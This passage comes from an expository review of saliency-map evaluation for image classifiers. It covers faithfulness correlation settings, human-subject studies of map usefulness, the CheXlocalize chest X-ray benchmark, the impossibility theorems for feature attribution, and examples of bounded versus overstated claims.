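The preprint limits this finding to one setting, with 20 trials per photograph, 224 random pixels removed in each trial, and a single random seed. That setting would make it hard for any map to score well. A photograph has 50,176 pixels, so each trial removes fewer than one in 200. If the dog's box covers 45% of the picture, about 100 of the 224 removed pixels will come from the box, and in 95% of trials the number will be between 86 and 115. The trials therefore damage the dog to nearly the same degree, so even a map that correctly highlights the whole dog has only tiny differences between trials to predict.

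Twenty trials also give a very noisy correlation. If two quantities are unrelated, their correlation over 20 trials has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23. The preprint reports a spread of 0.22 to 0.25 between photographs, which is about what unrelated quantities would produce. The software's default of 100 trials would reduce that standard deviation to 0.10.

The benchmark also takes absolute values, which can lower the correlation for methods with signed maps. If removing the cup raises the "dog" score, a correct signed map predicts that rise, but taking absolute values changes the prediction to a fall.

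However, the published averages typically lie about 0.03 from zero, while noise between photographs should account for only about 0.007 when averaged over 1,000 independent photographs. The photographs may not have been independent, for example if they shared the same random sets of pixels. Or there may be small real differences between methods that change from network to network. The Friedman test would not detect these, because it tests whether some methods do better than others on most networks.

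The preprint's second removal score, the faithfulness estimate, hides 448 pixels at a time and correlates their saliency with the model's response. It gave a $p$-value of 0.011, or 0.055 after correction. The preprint treats this as inconclusive because eight networks are too few to detect modest differences. The score was also unstable across networks, with Grad-CAM getting 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

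The null result is a good reason not to choose a saliency method by faithfulness correlation at these settings. It is much weaker evidence about tests that remove whole patches, which would make the trials differ more, or that use more trials, signed maps and a fill that resembles real photographs. The preprint calls for more realistic fills. A tester can also check a setting on a model trained to depend on a watermark, like those of Zhou and colleagues. If a map of the watermark scores about the same as random noise there, a near-zero result on an ordinary model is no evidence against its maps.

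## What scores say about usefulness, and what no score can settle

A tester can compute every score described so far without anyone looking at a map. But people usually want saliency maps to look at, often to help them decide whether to trust an answer or predict what the model will do next. Several experiments have measured how well people do these tasks with different maps, and some have compared the results with the maps' scores.

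### Judging whether the classifier is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested 320 lay people. Each participant saw a photograph, ResNet-34's top answer and the network's confidence in it, and decided whether the answer was right. One group saw only this, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, or the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class, as measured by the network. Another group saw maps from a salient-object detector, which highlights the most eye-catching object without using the classifier.

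Each person judged 30 photographs, either from ImageNet or from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Overall, the network classified a third of the photographs correctly and another third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail.

| Shown with the answer and its confidence | ImageNet, correct judgements (%) | Stanford Dogs, correct judgements (%) |
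|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map could be due to chance, and people who saw Grad-CAM maps scored only 0.2 points higher than people who saw no map. On the dog images, people who saw extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than people who saw no map. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the heat maps often cover a large part of a dog's body without picking out the feature that distinguishes one breed from another.

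This mix of photographs is much harder than ordinary use, so Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often easy and hard cases occur in ImageNet. The best group with heat maps then reached 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence and 80.8% for a rule that accepts any answer above a fixed confidence. All three heat-map groups beat that rule by about 6 to 8 points, including the group that saw the salient-object detector's maps. Those maps contain no information about the classifier, so at least some of the gain must come from something else, such as drawing attention to the object. People who saw these maps also rejected more answers than the others, which helps whenever the network is wrong.

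The study also compared localisation scores with people's accuracy, using 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for box accuracy. The other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy between photographs.

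The true link may be somewhat stronger, because only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map. Suppose the chance of a correct judgement averages 80% across photographs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With two judges per photograph, a score that predicted this chance perfectly would correlate at only 0.63 with the measured accuracy. The measured 0.22 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.35, which is still modest. The network was right about all of these photographs, so the correlations don't show whether well-localised maps help people to catch its mistakes.

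A smaller test with 11 machine learning researchers had a similar outcome. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who saw similar training photographs were right 76.7% of the time. Even if all 330 judgements were independent, the standard error would be about 5 points, so this 8.7-point difference is weak evidence that the photographs were better.

### Predicting what the model will do

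In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked whether saliency maps help people learn general rules about a model. Their 1,150 online participants first studied images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without maps. Hiding the maps matters because a map can reveal the answer for one image without helping people predict the next.

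The utility score divides the accuracy of people who trained with maps by the accuracy of people who trained without them, so a score of 1 means the maps made no difference. The table combines three sessions for each of three tasks. In the first task, the classifier used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. The second task used leaves that non-experts find hard to classify, and the third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier misclassified.

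| Maps used in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control maps that ignore the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the huskies and the least useful for ImageNet, where no method improved on training without maps. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall, although Grad-CAM has a slightly higher average in their results (1.11 against 1.09). Either ranking depends heavily on the choice of tasks, since there were only three. They also report that none of the faithfulness scores they examined predicted when maps would help people. A localisation score would have been misleading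 for the huskies, because maps that drew people's attention to the snow and grass would have counted as misses.

*Sparks of Explainability*, the doctoral thesis of Thomas Fel, who co-wrote this study, concludes that saliency maps can expose biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones. It suggests this may be because models reason too differently from people, or because the maps reveal too little, showing where a model looks but not what it sees there. For example, a map that highlights a leaf doesn't show whether the network used the leaf's outline, veins or colour.

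### When the best scores and the best results disagree

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on both automatic scores and people's performance. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 trials, participants saw three photographs of one ImageNet class with their maps. They estimated how often ResNet50 classifies images of that class correctly, then predicted whether it would be right about each of six more photographs.

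| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of accuracy estimates (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions (%) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Energy score (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |

People did best with Grad-CAM, although its lead over guided backpropagation in the second row could be luck. The differences are small, and nobody did well, since guessing would give 50% wrong predictions. Every group saw maps, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the three methods helped. Grad-CAM may also have had an advantage in presentation, because its colours lay over a clear photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation had none behind it. Participants' trust and satisfaction didn't differ between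 the methods, so asking people which maps they like wouldn't have shown which ones they used best.

Guided backpropagation did best on four of the study's seven automatic scores. Kares and colleagues suggest that it may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most. Its failure in the randomisation test is a strong reason to doubt this.

Within a method, the energy score predicted people's results better than localisation scores had in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. When the energy score was 0.1 higher, people's accuracy estimates were closer to the truth by about 1.4 points for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points for guided backpropagation. There was no clear link for LIME. However, all of this evidence came from the same 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not for other differences between classes. A few classes whose accuracy was easy to guess could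 therefore have produced the link. The link is also no help in choosing between methods, because Grad-CAM had the lowest average energy score but the best human results.

### Chest X-rays

The CheXlocalize benchmark applies localisation scores to a medical task. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, a lung lesion or an implanted device, on a test set of 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists, who knew which findings were present, outlined the findings again and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two radiologists is the human benchmark. Because experts disagree about where many findings end, the highest average IoU they reached for any finding was only 0.72.

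CheXlocalize tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion. Grad-CAM on a group of DenseNet121 networks generally localised best, so it was compared with the human benchmark. The comparison left out findings that the networks had missed, so that classification mistakes would not lower the score.

Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' (95% interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). These are relative differences, not percentage points. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for the hit rate. Grad-CAM generally did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregularly shaped. It had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and lung tissue filled with fluid.

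The IoU also rose with the network's confidence, which could suggest that doctors can rely more on the maps for confident predictions. But the analysis itself created part of this link, because the researchers replaced the map with an empty one whenever the network's probability fell below a threshold. Hit rates, which didn't involve this step, rose with confidence for only four of the ten findings.

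A low score in this benchmark could be due to the map, the network or both. The networks were very good at detecting implanted devices, with an AUROC of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but Grad-CAM's peak fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. The networks may recognise these patients by something else, such as other signs of surgery, in which case the maps are right, or they may use the device and the maps miss it. Zhang and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in their paper on AttributionLab, but still consider comparisons with marked boxes useful for debugging.

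Three checks would help to separate these explanations:

- **Edit the X-rays.** The tester paints out the device with realistic tissue and, in a second copy, paints out an area of the same shape elsewhere. If the "device" score falls only in the first copy, the network used the device, and a map that misses it is wrong.
- **Plant a clue.** If Grad-CAM also misses a small marker that the same kind of network was trained to depend on, the method is at fault.
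- **Match the resolution.** Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid, stretched over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, has cells about 143 pixels wide, far wider than a catheter. The tester can redraw the radiologists' outlines on the same grid and score the maps again. If most of the gap disappears, the coarse grid caused it.

Zhou and colleagues planted a clue in text by giving reviews random labels, then changing every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using these words. But its attention weights, which people often read as a saliency map for text, put just 8.6% of their total on them. The words made up 7.9% of the text, so the map was barely better than an even spread, and the fault clearly lies with the map rather than the model.

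### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some readings of a saliency map fail for mathematical reasons. The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau and three co-authors, concerns complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The user wants to know how the output changes if one feature moves slightly from its current value, but the map compares the current input with a baseline that may be far away.

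Suppose a model's input is a single pixel, with a baseline brightness of 0 and a current brightness of 0.5. Completeness requires the pixel's attribution to equal the model's output at 0.5 minus its output at 0, regardless of the output at brightnesses in between or nearby.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | If the pixel gets slightly brighter | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | output rises | 1 |
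| B | 0 | 1 | output falls | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | output stays the same | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | output rises | 0 |

A, B and C have the same attribution, so the map can't show whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. D has zero attribution but responds to the pixel. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features.

The theorem applies only if the class of models is rich enough to contain such cases. Large enough ReLU networks qualify because they can represent any function made of straight pieces. The baseline must also lie outside the small range the user is asking about, as a black image normally does.

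Suppose the user must decide between two possible behaviours near the current input, for example whether the output stays flat or changes, and has only the attribution to go on. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models whose output changes, and specificity is the lowest over all models whose output stays flat. For any decision rule,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

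A coin toss reaches 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than that. Positive saliency therefore doesn't show that increasing a feature would raise the score, and zero saliency doesn't show that the model ignores it. Misreading a zero can have practical consequences. The paper quotes a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

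Extra assumptions can restore these inferences. If the model is linear, the attributions recover its behaviour exactly. If the user asks only about extremely small changes, the plain gradient gives a reliable answer. Otherwise, the user can query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. A test with $n$ random queries never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

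$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, however, and the paper estimates roughly 20,000 for ten pixels that can all change at once. Testing one particular change, such as removing a watermark, takes far fewer, because running the model with and without the watermark shows the effect on each image.

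### Replies to the theorems

A defender of Integrated Gradients can reply that the method is meant to divide the change in output from the baseline among the features. The theorem doesn't rule out that use. This is a good defence, but it doesn't help people who use the map to predict what would happen if they changed the image.

The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods may do better on trained networks than on the models in the proof, but the paper offers two pieces of evidence against relying on this. In a simple family of one-feature models with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the attribution was wrong for at least a quarter of the models. In experiments with trained networks on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were also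 close to guessing on images.

The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range. Most people use heat maps to learn about regions, and changing one pixel rarely affects a classifier's output. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments don't show how often maps mislead people about regions of real images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It recommends methods that give credit to groups, because it proves a positive result for them. It also criticises the earlier theorems for offering no clear way forward, which is a little unfair, since Bilodeau and co-authors include the guarantee for repeated queries.

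The theorems are also narrower than some summaries suggest. The main theorem doesn't cover methods that lack completeness, such as Grad-CAM and RISE, yet Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. The exclusion of these methods from the theorem doesn't show that their maps reliably predict what a change in the image would do.

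### Stating a bounded claim

Saliency maps need their assumptions stated, and so do claims based on scores. A bounded claim specifies the model, the data, the behaviour and the test, along with a baseline where one exists. An overclaim leaves out some of these and usually presents a result about one behaviour as a result about another. The numbers in the last row of the table are invented.

| Overclaim | Bounded claim |
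|---|---|
| Grad-CAM shows what the network relies on. | For ResNet50 on the VOC07 test photographs, Grad-CAM's peak fell within 15 pixels of the labelled object's box in 90.4% of trials, averaged over classes. The image centre scored 69.6%. |
| Saliency maps help people understand AI. | For one classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, people who trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its answers on new images in the last session. People who trained without maps predicted 62.9%. |
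| The networks ignore implanted devices, because the maps miss them. | For the DenseNet121 networks on CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's peak fell on the device in 35.5% of the cases scored. Nobody has tested whether removing the device changes the output. |
| The network doesn't use the watermark, because its saliency is zero. | Replacing the watermark with realistic tissue in 500 X-rays from one hospital changed the network's "pneumonia" probability by less than 0.01 in 490 of them. |

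The bounded claims are longer, but a reader can repeat the tests and see where the results stop applying. The watermark claim, for example, covers one network, one hospital and one way of filling the gap. If the hospital retrains the network, someone has to run the test again. The watermark did make a difference in ten X-rays, and those are the ones to look at next.

Even when a claim about what a network used has been well tested, people must still decide whether to use the network. Suppose edits to the kitchen photographs show that the classifier recognises dogs by the cup. This may be harmless in a program that sorts one family's holiday pictures, where the dog and the cup appear together, but unacceptable in one that an animal shelter uses to count dogs. No localisation, removal or usefulness score can settle the decision, because it depends on where the classifier will be used and what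 harm its mistakes will do.
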